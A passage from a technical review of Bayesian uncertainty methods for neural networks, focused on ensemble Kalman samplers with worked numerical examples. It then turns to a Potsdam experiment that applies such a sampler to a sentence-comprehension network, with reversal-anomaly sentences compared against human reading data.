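Sampling also makes prediction slower, because the computer has to run the input through the network once for every stored set of weights and then average the results. Ten chains with 100 samples each need 1,000 passes, whereas an ordinary ensemble of ten networks needs ten. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a prediction from a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as long as one from an ordinary network, even with the work spread over several processors.

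The simplest saving is to keep fewer samples. Neighboring samples in a chain resemble each other, so every tenth sample may be nearly as useful as all of them. But Sommer and Rügamer recommend storing most samples, since disk space is cheap, and then compressing them into a smaller set chosen for the task. They consider this compression the main unsolved problem for practical use.

Last-layer inference samples only the final layer's weights, which avoids most of the computation. The network computes the features once per input, and each sampled last layer then needs only a small multiplication, so a thousand draws may add little computation to a single forward pass. However, all the draws share the same features, so the spread among them cannot reveal feature collapse in the earlier layers.

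## The ensemble Kalman filter as a way to sample weights

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Langevin sampling move one set of weights at a time. Researchers often run several chains side by side, but the chains exchange no information. The ensemble Kalman filter (EnKF) moves a group of particles together. Each particle is one set of weights, and the filter uses the differences between particles to calculate how to move each one.

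### Origins in forecasting

Simulations of the ocean and the atmosphere drift away from reality, so forecasters keep correcting them with new measurements. The measurements contain errors too, so the size of each correction should depend on how reliable the simulation and the measurement are. Rudolf Kalman published a formula for calculating the correction in 1960. It needs the covariance between every pair of variables in the simulation, which for a million variables means a table with a trillion entries. In 1994 Geir Evensen proposed running the simulation many times from slightly different starting points and estimating the covariances from the differences between the runs. *The Ensemble Kalman Inversion Race* (Gjini, Morzfeld and colleagues, 2025) places the origin of these methods in oceanography and lists weather prediction and reservoir engineering among their successes.

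The method needs only the model's outputs, not its derivatives, so it suits simulators that nobody can differentiate. The runs within one step are independent, so many processors can share them. Gjini and colleagues show how much avoiding derivatives can help. They adjusted the settings of small chaotic models, similar to simplified weather models, until averages from short simulations matched given data. Randomness in the short simulations made the loss so bumpy that a standard derivative-based method got stuck near its starting point in all five test problems. The ensemble methods did better because they compare particles that lie far apart, which smooths over the bumps.

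Neural networks are easier to differentiate. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, computes the derivatives for all the weights with little more computation than running the network. *Informative Neural Ensemble Kalman Learning* (Trautner, Margolis and Ravela, 2020) showed that the filter can still replace backpropagation on small problems. With 100 particles, the filter trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units to predict house prices, and within five passes through the data its error was similar to that of well-tuned backpropagation. With 1,000 particles, it also trained a small classifier of handwritten digits to a competitive accuracy. These tests show that the filter can find good weights, but not that the spread of the particles is a good measure of uncertainty. Trautner and colleagues note that the total prediction error came largely from bias, which the spread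 does not include.

### One update by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and its output is simply $w$. Three particles, at −1, 0 and 1, represent the prior. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, dividing by the number of particles minus one. A measurement of the output gives 2, with a noise variance of 1. The update has three steps:

1. Compute the Kalman gain, which is the share of the gap between measurement and prediction that the filter should close. It equals the variance of the particles divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance, so here it is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.
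2. Move the mean by the gain times the gap: 0 + 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1.
3. Shrink each particle's distance from the mean by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.71$.

The particles end up at 0.29, 1 and 1.71, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the same mean and variance for a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

Moving each particle by the gain times its own gap would give the right mean but too small a variance. The particle at −1 has a gap of 3 and would move to 0.5, and the others would move to 1 and 1.5. Their variance would be 0.25, half the correct value. One version of the filter corrects this on average by giving each particle its own copy of the measurement with fresh random noise added. The version in the example shrinks the particles' distances from the mean by exactly the right amount and needs no random numbers.

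With many weights $w$ and model outputs $g$, the gain becomes a matrix:

$$K = C_{wg}\,(C_{gg} + R)^{-1}$$

Here $C_{wg}$ holds the covariances between the weights and the outputs across the particles, $C_{gg}$ holds the covariances among the outputs, and $R$ is the noise covariance. The covariances computed from the particles take the place of a derivative. If the output were $3w$ instead of $w$, the same three particles would give outputs of −3, 0 and 3. The covariance between weight and output would be 3 and the output variance 9, so the gain would be 3/(9 + 1) = 0.3. A measurement of 6 would move the mean to 1.8, which is again the exact posterior mean. The slope of 3 never has to be supplied, because the particles' outputs already reflect it.

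### Exact for straight lines, approximate for curves

If the prior is normal, the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the posterior is also normal, and a normal distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance. Stavrinides and Qian (2025), in *An ensemble Kalman approach to randomized maximum likelihood estimation*, give them for a model with matrix $H$, measurements $y$, and a prior with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $C_0$:

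$$C = \bigl(H^\top R^{-1} H + C_0^{-1}\bigr)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = C\,\bigl(H^\top R^{-1} y + C_0^{-1}\mu_0\bigr)$$

The Kalman update computes this mean and covariance exactly. The only error comes from the particles, whose mean and covariance may differ from those of the intended prior.

The filter can fail when the model is nonlinear. Suppose the output is $w^2$, the particles are again at −1, 0 and 1, and the measurement is 4 with a noise variance of 1. The outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Because the particles at −1 and 1 have the same output, the covariance between weight and output is 0, so the gain is 0 and no particle moves. The true posterior has two peaks, near −1.87 and 1.87. This case is extreme because the particles lie symmetrically around the bottom of the curve. With particles at 1, 2 and 3, the estimated slope would be positive and the particles would move in the right direction, but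 they would still miss the negative peak.

### Why repeated updates shrink to a point

One update is rarely enough for a nonlinear model, so practitioners often apply the same data repeatedly, as in ensemble Kalman inversion (EKI). In the first example, a second update on the measurement of 2 moves the mean from 1 to 1.33 and the variance from 0.5 to 0.33. After 99 updates the mean is 1.98 and the variance is 0.01, which would be correct for 99 separate measurements of 2, but there is only one.

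The particles therefore collapse onto the weight that fits the data best. Treating the prior as an extra measurement moves this weight from 2 to 1, the most probable value under the posterior, but the particles still collapse. According to Stavrinides and Qian, the particles of basic EKI approach the solution of a linear problem at a rate of $1/\sqrt{i}$ after $i$ iterations, so in the long run the algorithm is an optimizer rather than a sampler. Gjini and colleagues likewise call EKI unsuitable for uncertainty quantification.

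The simplest of several ways to turn the optimizer back into a sampler is to use only a fraction of the data's information in each step and stop when the fractions add up to 1. For example, ten steps that each treat the noise variance as 10 instead of 1 give the same posterior variance of 0.5 as one full update.

Stavrinides and Qian instead give each particle its own noisy copy of the data, which stays fixed through all the iterations, so each particle moves towards a different solution. In the example with the prior as an extra measurement, a particle has a noisy measurement $2 + \varepsilon$ and a noisy prior value $0 + \delta$, and it ends halfway between them, at $1 + (\varepsilon + \delta)/2$. If both kinds of noise have variance 1, the final positions have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, matching the posterior. Stavrinides and Qian prove that for linear problems the particles converge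 exponentially fast to samples from the posterior.

Covariance inflation restores the spread of the particles before each update. Che, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Exploration in Ensemble Kalman Inversion via Covariance Inflation and Projected Dropout*, multiply each particle's distance from the mean by $1/\sqrt{1 - \Delta\tau}$, which multiplies the particles' variance by $1/(1 - \Delta\tau)$. They also give the data less weight in each update by using a noise variance of $R/\Delta\tau$. In their tests they set $\Delta\tau$ to 0.5, which doubles both variances. The table applies their formulas to the example, where the exact posterior has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. Both columns include the prior as an extra measurement.

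| Updates | Plain EKI: mean and variance | With inflation: mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.86 and 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.93 and 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 and 0.50 |

Che and colleagues prove that in linear problems each update with inflation multiplies the error by about $1 - \Delta\tau$, even when the data determine some directions far better than others. The prior is essential because inflation makes the variance grow without limit in any direction that neither the data nor the prior constrains.

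### From measurements to labels

A classifier's labels do not equal a prediction plus Gaussian noise. *Affine Invariant Ensemble Transform Methods to Improve Predictive Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Bhandari, Pidstrigach and Reich, 2023) extends the filter to classification. The method first trains a ReLU network in the ordinary way and freezes everything except the last layer. For two labels, fitting the last layer is then logistic regression, in which the probability of label 1 for training example $n$ is $p_n = \sigma(w \cdot \phi_n)$, where $\phi_n$ are the example's features and $w$ the last-layer weights.

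Their preferred method, which they call the deterministic second-order dynamical sampler, moves $J$ particles $w_1, \dots, w_J$ through an artificial time $s$:

$$\frac{dw_j}{ds} = -\frac{1}{2}P\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(\bar R\,\Phi^\top(w_j - m) + 2(\bar p - y)\bigr) + P_0^{-1}(w_j + m - 2m_0)\Bigr] + \frac{1}{2}(w_j - m)$$

The matrix $\Phi$ has the features of one training example in each column, $m$ and $P$ are the current mean and covariance of the particles, and $m_0$ and $P_0$ are those of the prior. A bar means an average over the particles. Each part of the equation has its own effect:

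- $\bar p - y$ is the gap between the average predicted probability and the label, for every training example. If an example with label 1 has an average probability of 0.7, its gap is −0.3. Multiplying by $\Phi$ and $-P$ turns the gaps into a shift, the same for all particles, that makes the predictions fit the labels better.
- $\bar R\,\Phi^\top(w_j - m)$ pulls each particle towards the mean. $\bar R$ contains the average of $p_n(1 - p_n)$ for each example, which is 0.25 when the probability is always 0.5 but only 0.01 when it is 0.99. Examples near the decision boundary therefore narrow the group most.
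- $P_0^{-1}(w_j + m - 2m_0)$ is the influence of the prior. It pulls the mean of the group towards the prior mean, and each particle towards the group's mean.
- $P$, in front of the large bracket, sets the size and direction of these movements. The group moves far in directions where the particles disagree and hardly at all where they agree.
- $\frac{1}{2}(w_j - m)$ pushes each particle away from the mean and keeps the group from collapsing.

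The factor $P$ also makes the method affine invariant, so changes of units do not affect it. Multiplying a feature by 10 would make the matching weight and its spread ten times smaller, and the predictions would follow the same path.

With a single weight, the inward pull and outward push change the ensemble's variance $P$ according to $dP/ds = P - AP^2$, where $A$ is the combined curvature from the data and the prior. If $A$ is 2, a variance of 1 shrinks and a variance of 0.25 grows, and both approach $1/A = 0.5$.

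Bhandari and colleagues derived the outward push from an earlier version of the sampler that used random noise, as Langevin sampling does. In the noisy version, each particle receives random kicks with covariance $P$ per unit of time, so a group with variance 1 gains 0.1 in variance over a time of 0.1. The deterministic version instead stretches the particles' distances from the mean at a rate of one half, which makes them 5% longer over the same time and also adds about 0.1 to the variance. Bhandari and colleagues prove that the two versions change the distribution in the same way as long as it is Gaussian. The deterministic version is random only in the starting positions, and its particles stop moving at equilibrium, which makes it easier to tell when to stop than with noisy particles, which keep moving.

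They also tested a simpler method that drops the prior terms and the outward push. This homotopy method (a homotopy is a continuous deformation) starts with particles drawn from the prior and stops at $s = 1$, when it has used the data exactly once. It needs small steps and initial particles from the right prior, while the second-order sampler can start from any normal distribution.

The equation contains $\Phi$, the exact derivative of the logits with respect to the last-layer weights, so this form of the sampler uses a derivative even though the filter doesn't need one. Bhandari and colleagues point to a derivative-free form, but it offers little benefit for one layer of a network. It helps more with simulators that produce data without giving their probability. *Gradient-Free Ensemble Transform Methods for Generalized Bayesian Inference in Generative Models* (Bhandari and Reich, 2026)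 replaces the likelihood with a measure of how much simulated data differ from real data, and estimates the direction of movement from the particles alone. On chaotic systems and on contaminated data, this was at least as accurate as derivative-based sampling and took much less computation.

### Taking finite steps

A computer has to follow the equation in steps of some size $\Delta s$, and a naive calculation can become unstable. Suppose there is one weight and one training example, and the product of $P$, $\bar R$ and the squared feature is 100. A step of 0.1 would multiply each particle's distance from the mean by 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = −4, so the particles would jump to the other side of the mean and end four times as far away. Bhandari and colleagues dampen the pull by replacing $\bar R$ with

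$$M = \bigl(\Delta s\,\Phi^\top P\,\Phi + \bar R^{-1}\bigr)^{-1}.$$

In the example, the distance is then multiplied by 0.55, and however strong the pull, this factor never falls below 0.5. (Their paper prints $\bar R$ where the formula above has $\bar R^{-1}$. This appears to be a misprint, because the printed formula would not approach the original equation as the steps get smaller.)

The first half of each sampler step applies the data terms with this damping, and the second applies the prior and the outward push, with similar damping for the prior. The matrix $M$ has a row and a column for every training example, so inverting it takes a great deal of computation on large datasets, and they suggest inverting only its diagonal. The program stops when the covariance of the particles changes by less than a chosen fraction between steps.

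### What the particles converge to

Bhandari and colleagues prove that a large group of particles behaves like an infinite one. They compare each real particle with an ideal particle that starts at the same place but moves as if the group were infinite. Up to any fixed time, the expected distance between the real and ideal groups shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{J}$ or faster, where $J$ is the number of particles, so four times as many particles at least halve the bound on this distance. The constant in the bound depends on the data and the length of the run, and they do not estimate it for a real network.

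The infinite group always has a normal distribution if it starts with one. At equilibrium its mean and covariance satisfy

$$m_* = m_0 - P_0\,\Phi(\bar p_* - y), \qquad P_* = \bigl(\Phi \bar R_* \Phi^\top + P_0^{-1}\bigr)^{-1}.$$

This is not the exact posterior, because the posterior of a logistic regression is not quite normal. Unlike Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampler would keep a small error even with unlimited particles and time. Bhandari and colleagues note that its equilibrium is the same as that of a method for Gaussian variational inference, so both give the same kind of normal approximation. The sampler also keeps the covariances between weights, which mean-field variational inference ignores.

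A small case shows the size of the error. It has one weight, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 2, and four training examples with a feature of 1, three of which have label 1. The table compares the solutions, including the probability of label 1 each gives for a fifth example with the same feature.

| Method | Mean of the weight | Variance | Probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
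| Maximum likelihood | 1.10 | none | 0.75 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Second-order sampler, infinite group | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Exact posterior | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The sampler comes closer than the Laplace approximation because it averages the curvature $p(1-p)$ over the whole group, while the Laplace approximation uses the curvature at the most probable weight. Both work reasonably well here because the posterior of a logistic regression with a normal prior has only one peak. Bhandari and colleagues say their methods extend easily to several layers or a whole network. The Gaussian approximation would be less reliable there, because the posterior could have many peaks.

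### Tests on points in a plane and on dogs and cats

Bhandari and colleagues first trained a small ReLU network to separate two classes of points in a plane. The network had 50 last-layer weights, and the sampler used 200 particles. They compared the sampler with four alternatives: the ordinary network trained by maximum likelihood, a deep ensemble of five networks, a last-layer Laplace approximation, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the last layer with 500 samples from seven chains.

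| Method | Confidence near the training points | Confidence far away |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | High, except close to the decision boundary | High |
| Five networks | High, with a wider uncertain zone at the boundary | High |
| Last-layer Laplace | Lower than with the Kalman samplers | Low |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Similar to the second-order sampler | Low |
| Second-order sampler | Highest among the Bayesian methods | Low |

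All the Bayesian methods labeled 29 of the 30 test points correctly (96.67%), the same as the ordinary network. Equal accuracy was to be expected, because if the weights have a normal distribution, so does the logit, and the averaged probability is above one half exactly when the mean logit is above zero. The averaged prediction therefore has the same label as a single network with the mean weights, and averaging changes only the confidence. In a similar test with several classes, the ordinary network and every Bayesian method were 99% accurate.

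The low confidence far from the data is also expected, given Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem about normal distributions over the last layer's weights. The agreement with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is better evidence for the sampler, because it suggests that the Gaussian approximation does little harm in a single layer. The main practical benefit is speed. Bhandari and colleagues found that the second-order sampler reached equilibrium sooner than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and took steps 100 times as large as the homotopy method's, but they give no running times.

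Their larger test used photographs of dogs and cats from CIFAR-10. The classifier was a ResNet10, a small residual network with 256 last-layer weights, and the sampler used 600 particles. Pictures from the other eight classes, such as trucks and birds, served as unfamiliar inputs. All the Bayesian methods again matched the ordinary network's accuracy of 98.01%. The ordinary network was overconfident on the unfamiliar pictures. The Bayesian versions were less confident on them, and the second-order sampler stayed confident on dogs and cats.

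Bhandari and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that their methods outperform the state of the art. They plot confidence and report accuracy, but do not report ECE, log loss or Brier score. Higher confidence near the training data is an improvement only if the accuracy matches it, and the plots don't compare the two. On two problems with two labels each, the sampler did separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than a single network's confidence did.

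### The directions that particles cannot reach

Each term in the sampler's equation moves a particle by either a multiple of its deviation from the mean or a product involving $P$. Since $P$ is built from the particles' deviations, both kinds of movement are combinations of those deviations, so the particles can never leave the space spanned by the starting ensemble. For example, if three particles with two weights each start at (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two weights in each particle stay equal, even if weights of 3 and 1 would fit the data better.

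The filter also treats any direction the particles don't span as certain. Twenty particles span at most 19 directions, so in a layer with 50 weights, at least 31 directions have no spread. This probably makes the network overconfident, and Bhandari and colleagues saw this in their test with points in a plane. As they raised the number of particles to 300, the region of high confidence shrank towards the training data. They recommend more particles than weights, although a smaller group still gave better uncertainty estimates near the decision boundary than the ordinary network.

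They also measured how the number of particles affects the estimated weights, using artificial data from a logistic regression with 20 known weights and 300 training examples. The table shows the distance between the particles' mean and the true weights, averaged over 100 runs.

| Particles | Homotopy method | Second-order sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.518 | 0.895 |
| 20 | 1.283 | 0.502 |
| 50 | 0.814 | 0.422 |
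| 100 | 0.484 | 0.282 |

The second-order sampler was better than the homotopy method at every ensemble size, and it did almost as well with 20 particles as the homotopy method did with 100. However, the error was still falling at 100 particles, which is five times the number of weights. The test also covers only the mean, so we can't tell from it whether the spread was right.

Using more particles than weights is impractical for large models. A last layer that connects 2,048 features to 1,000 labels has about two million weights, so an ensemble with more particles than that would contain more than four trillion numbers. Weather forecasters can use far fewer particles than variables because they can ignore apparent correlations between distant places. Gjini and colleagues expect this technique, known as localization, to let ensemble methods handle many more unknowns, but they leave open whether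 the form that works well in weather forecasting can work for neural networks, whose weights have no locations on a map.

Inflation stretches the group only within the space it already spans, so it does not help with this problem. Che and colleagues combine it with dropout, which sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero. In the example with two equal weights, dropping the second coordinate turns the distance (1, 1) into (1, 0), which points away from the diagonal. At each iteration, their algorithm runs the model on these altered particles and moves the mean using only the part of the response that the original particles could not have produced. The method roughly doubles the number of model runs. For linear problems, they prove that the expected loss converges exponentially to its minimum, provided the starting group has some variation in every coordinate.

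One test used 21 particles to estimate 100 unknowns, and the solution included up to ten directions outside the span of the initial particles. With inflation alone, the method stopped improving once it had found the best solution within that span. Adding dropout reduced the error further, but more slowly when the data determined some directions much better than others. On three nonlinear problems with 100 unknowns, the combined method kept its particles spread out and reached lower losses than an earlier dropout method whose particles collapsed.

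Che and colleagues' dropout moves only the mean, so the spread stays within the original space. This improves the best estimate but leaves the uncertainty in the missing directions at zero, and that is the uncertainty that matters for calibration. Their last experiment, which reconstructed airflow on a sphere from wind measurements in the northern hemisphere, is consistent with this. It had 63 unknowns, and using 60 particles gave more uncertainty about the unobserved southern hemisphere than using 30. Che and colleagues suggest that the larger group may simply have covered more directions. None of their tests involved neural network weights.

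### Choosing a prior for the weights

The starting ensemble usually comes from the prior, so a poor prior can both pull the particles towards bad weights and limit where they can go. Gjini and colleagues needed an informative prior for the 61 weights of a network that supplied the driving force in a chaotic model, but found no clear guidelines for choosing one. A prior with mean 0 and a moderate standard deviation made every simulation break down.

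Next, they used the knowledge that the force should vary smoothly. They drew random smooth functions, trained a network on each, and used the mean and covariance of the resulting weights as the prior. But networks with weights drawn from this prior did not necessarily produce functions like the original smooth ones. Averaging the weights loses information because different sets of weights can describe the same function while their average describes another. With this prior, one of the four ensemble methods reached the target accuracy in only about 3% of runs, and another failed in nearly half of the runs at the strictest target. The two most reliable methods needed about 200 particles.

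All four methods worked reliably with a prior centered on a network that Gjini and colleagues had fitted to a shifted and compressed copy of the correct answer. They also needed fewer particles, typically one to three per unknown for the two most reliable methods. Users can build such a prior only if they already know roughly what the network should compute. These experiments measured how quickly the methods found good weights and did not assess the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

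The last-layer sampler avoids the worst of this difficulty. Ordinary training has already produced the features, and the logistic regression on top of them has a single best solution, so a simple prior is less likely to steer the particles toward poor weights. Bhandari and colleagues used a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 for every weight in their test on points in a plane. The prior still affects the sampler's confidence. In the case with four training examples, raising the prior variance from 2 to 20 would bring the sampler's probability of label 1 closer to the maximum-likelihood value of 0.75.

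## Ambiguous sentences: a Kalman-sampled network against an ordinary one

Earlier tests of the last-layer sampler compared it with other algorithms. Tests on language also allow a comparison with people, who misread sentences too. In 2025 a University of Potsdam team that included two of the sampler's developers applied it to a small network that models sentence comprehension. The team's starting point was that such networks can be very certain even when they misinterpret a sentence, while people often seem less sure.

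The test sentences were reversal anomalies, such as "The pizza eats the woman". The grammar makes the pizza the agent (the one performing the action) and the woman the patient (the one undergoing it), but knowledge of the world suggests the opposite.

### How people read reversed sentences

The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira published the best-known measurements in 2003, from experiments in which people listened to sentences and then named either the agent or the patient. *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, by Cutter, Paterson and Filik, summarizes her results. When the agent came first, listeners were right about 96% of the time, whether or not the sentence was plausible. When the patient came first, as in a passive, they were right about 86% of the time on plausible sentences and 72% on implausible ones. Listeners who heard "The dog was bitten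 by the man" often answered that the dog did the biting.

Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, repeated the experiment with yes-or-no questions and analyzed the answers of 72 people. The table shows how often they were right about the agent.

| Sentence | Type | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The angler caught the fish. | Plausible active | 99.5% |
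| The fish caught the angler. | Implausible active | 91% |
| The fish was caught by the angler. | Plausible passive | 90% |
| The angler was caught by the fish. | Implausible passive | 74% |

About a quarter of the answers on implausible passives were wrong. But "The pizza eats the woman" is an active sentence, and people answered 91% of the questions about such sentences correctly. A network that imitated human readers would favor its grammatical reading by a wide margin.

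Psychologists disagree about what causes the errors. Ferreira argues that people combine slow grammatical analysis with two shortcuts: treating the first noun as the agent and preferring the likelier event. Markus Bader and Michael Meng argue that people understand the sentence correctly but make mistakes when they have to recall the roles to answer a question. In their experiments, people who only had to judge whether a sentence was plausible were highly accurate on every type of sentence. Cutter and colleagues also found no sign of misreading when they measured how fast people read a follow-up sentence. Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues (2019), in *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember*, found that people read passives faster than actives and made more errors on passives only when they were asked who did what.

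Other experiments support Ferreira. Burnsky and Staub, in *Cloze completions reveal misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences*, asked people to complete fragments such as "The teacher saw which student the pencil had …". Many wrote "sharpened", although the fragment stayed on the screen, so they didn't have to remember it. Burnsky and Staub estimate that people may reverse the roles more than 40% of the time in such fragments. Arkhipova, Vasishth and Rabovsky, in *Event plausibility influences language comprehension in reversal anomalies*, recorded the brain activity of 159 people reading German sentences. The P600, a brain response associated with reanalysis, increased on reversed sentences that people later interpreted correctly, but not on those they misread. This difference appeared before anyone had asked them a question, which is hard to explain if all the errors arise in memory.

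A model of comprehension should not reproduce the errors if Bader and Meng are right, but should reproduce them at different rates for different sentence types if Ferreira is right.

### The Sentence Gestalt model

James McClelland and colleagues introduced the Sentence Gestalt model in 1989. It reads a sentence one word at a time, and each word changes the activity of a hidden layer that represents the whole event. A second part of the network takes this layer and a query, such as the agent role, and outputs a number for each possible answer. The network learns to answer these queries by training on computer-generated events and sentences that describe them. Rabovsky, Hansen and McClelland, in *Modelling the N400 brain potential as change in a probabilistic representation*, found that with more training the model's outputs moved closer to the true conditional probabilities in the training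 sentences, as the scoring-rule argument for single networks predicts.

They used the model to explain the N400, a brain response that is usually larger when a word does not fit its context. They measured how much each word changes the model's hidden layer and treated this as the counterpart of the N400. Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2024) point out that such small models help researchers by providing an explicit mechanism for a brain response.

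The model still represents the egg as the patient after the verb in "At breakfast, the egg eats". In a version with Dutch word order, the pine remains the patient throughout "The pine has the man watered". The verb changed the hidden layer only slightly more in reversed sentences than in ordinary ones (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.12 to 0.28), whereas a verb that did not fit the event at all changed it by a further 0.40 to 2.0. The network therefore probably represents "the egg eats" much like a sentence about someone eating an egg. A Bayesian treatment of the last layer can use only whatever small difference remains in the representation from the earlier layers.

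### The Potsdam experiment

The Potsdam team generated 10,000 synthetic sentences, and their ordinary network was 97.84% accurate on test sentences. They then applied the ensemble Kalman sampler to the last layer, with a prior centered on the weights found by ordinary training. They repeated the comparison with ten trained models and eight ordinary sentences, each paired with its reversed version.

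On ordinary sentences, the sampled and the fixed versions gave nearly the same answers. On reversed sentences, the fixed network confidently chose the plausible reading, with the woman as the agent and the pizza as the patient. The sampled version lowered the probabilities of these plausible roles and raised those of the roles that the grammar indicates (paired t statistics of 4.69 and 6.10). It also lowered the probabilities of irrelevant words, which name nothing in the sentence (t = −5.42).

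A paired t statistic is the average difference between two versions divided by the standard error of that average. With eight or ten pairs of values, chance alone would produce a t beyond ±2.4 less than 5% of the time, so the changes were very consistent. But the statistic does not measure how large they were. A difference of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a t of 4, and so does a difference of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1. The sampled version may have been slightly or much less confident in the wrong roles than the fixed one.

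### Why the fixed network was so confident

The ordinary network can express doubt even though its weights are fixed, because it outputs probabilities and nothing in its design prevents it from giving 0.6 to the woman and 0.4 to the pizza. It gave a high probability to one reading because of what it had learned. Suppose that in every training sentence about eating, a person eats and comes first. Then the rule that the first noun is the agent and the rule that the person is the agent both fit the training data perfectly. "The pizza eats the woman" is the first sentence for which the rules give different answers, and nothing in training pushed the network to divide its probability between them. Its confidence on this unfamiliar input was misplaced, much like that of ReLU networks far from their training data.

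Rabovsky and colleagues had already shown that different training sentences change this behavior. They trained an ordinary Sentence Gestalt network on events in which either participant could be the agent, such as a poacher and a fox, with the poacher usually hunting the fox. When a sentence had the fox hunting the poacher, the network's outputs showed what they call "unresolved conflict" between word order and the likelier event, whereas its interpretation of the usual version was clear. The published outputs are averages over eight such scenarios, so some of the conflict may come from averaging confident but opposite answers. Even so, the result is good evidence that a single set of weights can produce uncertain outputs for a reversed sentence if training has made both readings possible.

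A fixed network trained on a different task can also detect the anomaly. Rabovsky and colleagues trained a simple network on the same sentences to predict the next word, and it gave the verb a slightly but consistently lower probability in reversed sentences than in ordinary ones. A larger network, trained on 23 million sentences from the web and tested on about 180 sentences of each type, showed a bigger difference in the same direction.

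### What the irrelevant words rule out

Sampling could have lowered the network's confidence simply by making every output less extreme. Temperature scaling does this, because dividing all the logits by a number greater than one raises low probabilities, including those of irrelevant words. The Potsdam team's most useful control is therefore their measurement of the probabilities of irrelevant words.

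Suppose the network has to choose the agent of "The pizza eats the woman" from three candidates and gives them logits of 5, 1 and 2. In the table, the sampled version has four sets of weights, three of which give the same probabilities as the fixed network. The fourth gives 0.136 to the woman, 0.004 to a chair and 0.860 to the pizza.

| Version | Woman | Chair | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 0.936 | 0.017 | 0.047 |
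| Temperature of 2 | 0.736 | 0.100 | 0.164 |
| Average over four sets of weights | 0.736 | 0.014 | 0.250 |

Both corrections lower the woman's probability by the same amount. Temperature scaling moves much of that probability to the chair, while averaging moves all of it to the pizza. The Potsdam results look like the bottom row, so a single temperature could not have produced them.

Averaging alone would also not usually produce this fall. If the sampled weights varied at random around the trained ones, the probabilities of irrelevant words would tend to rise a little. For example, applying the sigmoid function to logits of −6, −4 and −2 gives an average probability of 0.047, compared with 0.018 for the middle logit alone. The sampled weights must therefore have given irrelevant words lower logits, on average, than the trained weights did. One possible reason is that the prior already contained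 what the network had learned from the training sentences. Updating such a prior on the same sentences counts them twice, which would further lower the probabilities of words those sentences had ruled out.

### Calibration and human hesitation

The team concluded that the Bayesian version is better calibrated, but reported no ECE, log loss or Brier score for either version. Whether lower confidence on eight reversed sentences is an improvement depends on what counts as a correct answer.

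Under the grammatical standard, the pizza is always the agent and any probability given to the woman is an error, but a listener who wants to know what the speaker meant may reasonably disagree. Suppose that speakers accidentally swap the two nouns in one sentence out of 100, and that women eat pizzas 10,000 times as often as pizzas eat women. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears "The pizza eats the woman" should then be about 99% sure that the speaker meant that the woman eats the pizza. Burnsky and Staub suggest that people may make inferences of this kind. Judged by what the speaker probably meant, the fixed network's confident answer would be nearly right, and the sampled version would be worse.

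Human answers could supply a third standard, but the team did not compare the network's probabilities with human response rates or test whether its uncertainty varies with sentence type as human errors do. To match the figures from Christianson and colleagues, the network should give the grammatical agent a probability of about 0.91 in an implausible active sentence and about 0.74 in an implausible passive. A version that was equally unsure about both would not match human responses.

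Response rates also don't show how unsure each person is. If 26% of answers are wrong, each listener may be slightly unsure, or about a quarter of the listeners may be completely confident in the wrong reading. *(Mis)interpretations of implausible passive sentences pattern with N400 amplitudes* (Rabovsky, Matsuki and McRae, 2019) reports a larger N400 when people understood an implausible passive correctly. When they misread it, the N400 was as small as for plausible sentences. This suggests that people who misread a sentence often notice nothing odd, and so resemble the overconfident fixed network.

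### Missing comparisons

The most obvious missing comparison is a deep ensemble, which the team could have made with little extra work by averaging the outputs of the ten networks it had already trained. Those networks may differ in their earlier layers, so they could disagree about a reversed sentence in ways that last layers sampled on top of one frozen network cannot.

The width of the prior also needs testing. The training sentences constrain the weights mainly on ordinary events, so the prior may largely determine how much the sampled weights disagree about reversed ones. If the fixed network's logit for the woman over the pizza is 4, the approximation for averaging a sigmoid over a normal distribution gives these probabilities:

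| Standard deviation of the logit | Probability that the woman is the agent |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed network) | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.69 |

A researcher could obtain almost any amount of doubt in this range by choosing the prior. No width would bring the probability below one half while the mean stays at 4. Human readers of active sentences favor the other reading about nine times out of ten, so matching them would require changing the mean or the earlier layers.

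Adding reversed sentences to the training data could provide that change. If one sentence in 50 described an unlikely event, an ordinary network could reduce its training error by using word order, and the experiment would show whether sampling still helps. The fox-and-poacher simulation suggests that much of the overconfidence would disappear, although it did not include a sampled network for comparison.

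The team's project, *Neural network modelling of brain responses during language comprehension*, has not published any of these tests. It was part of SFB 1294, a research center in Potsdam, ran from July 2021 to December 2025, and will not continue. One of its aims was to compare how well networks trained with Bayesian and ordinary algorithms account for brain recordings, but its publication list contains no such comparison for the Sentence Gestalt model.

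## Ordinary ensembles against sampled posteriors

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts, and it needs no sampler or convergence checks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularized the method in 2016, and its supporters think a handful of networks gives most of the benefit that Bayesians expect from a posterior.

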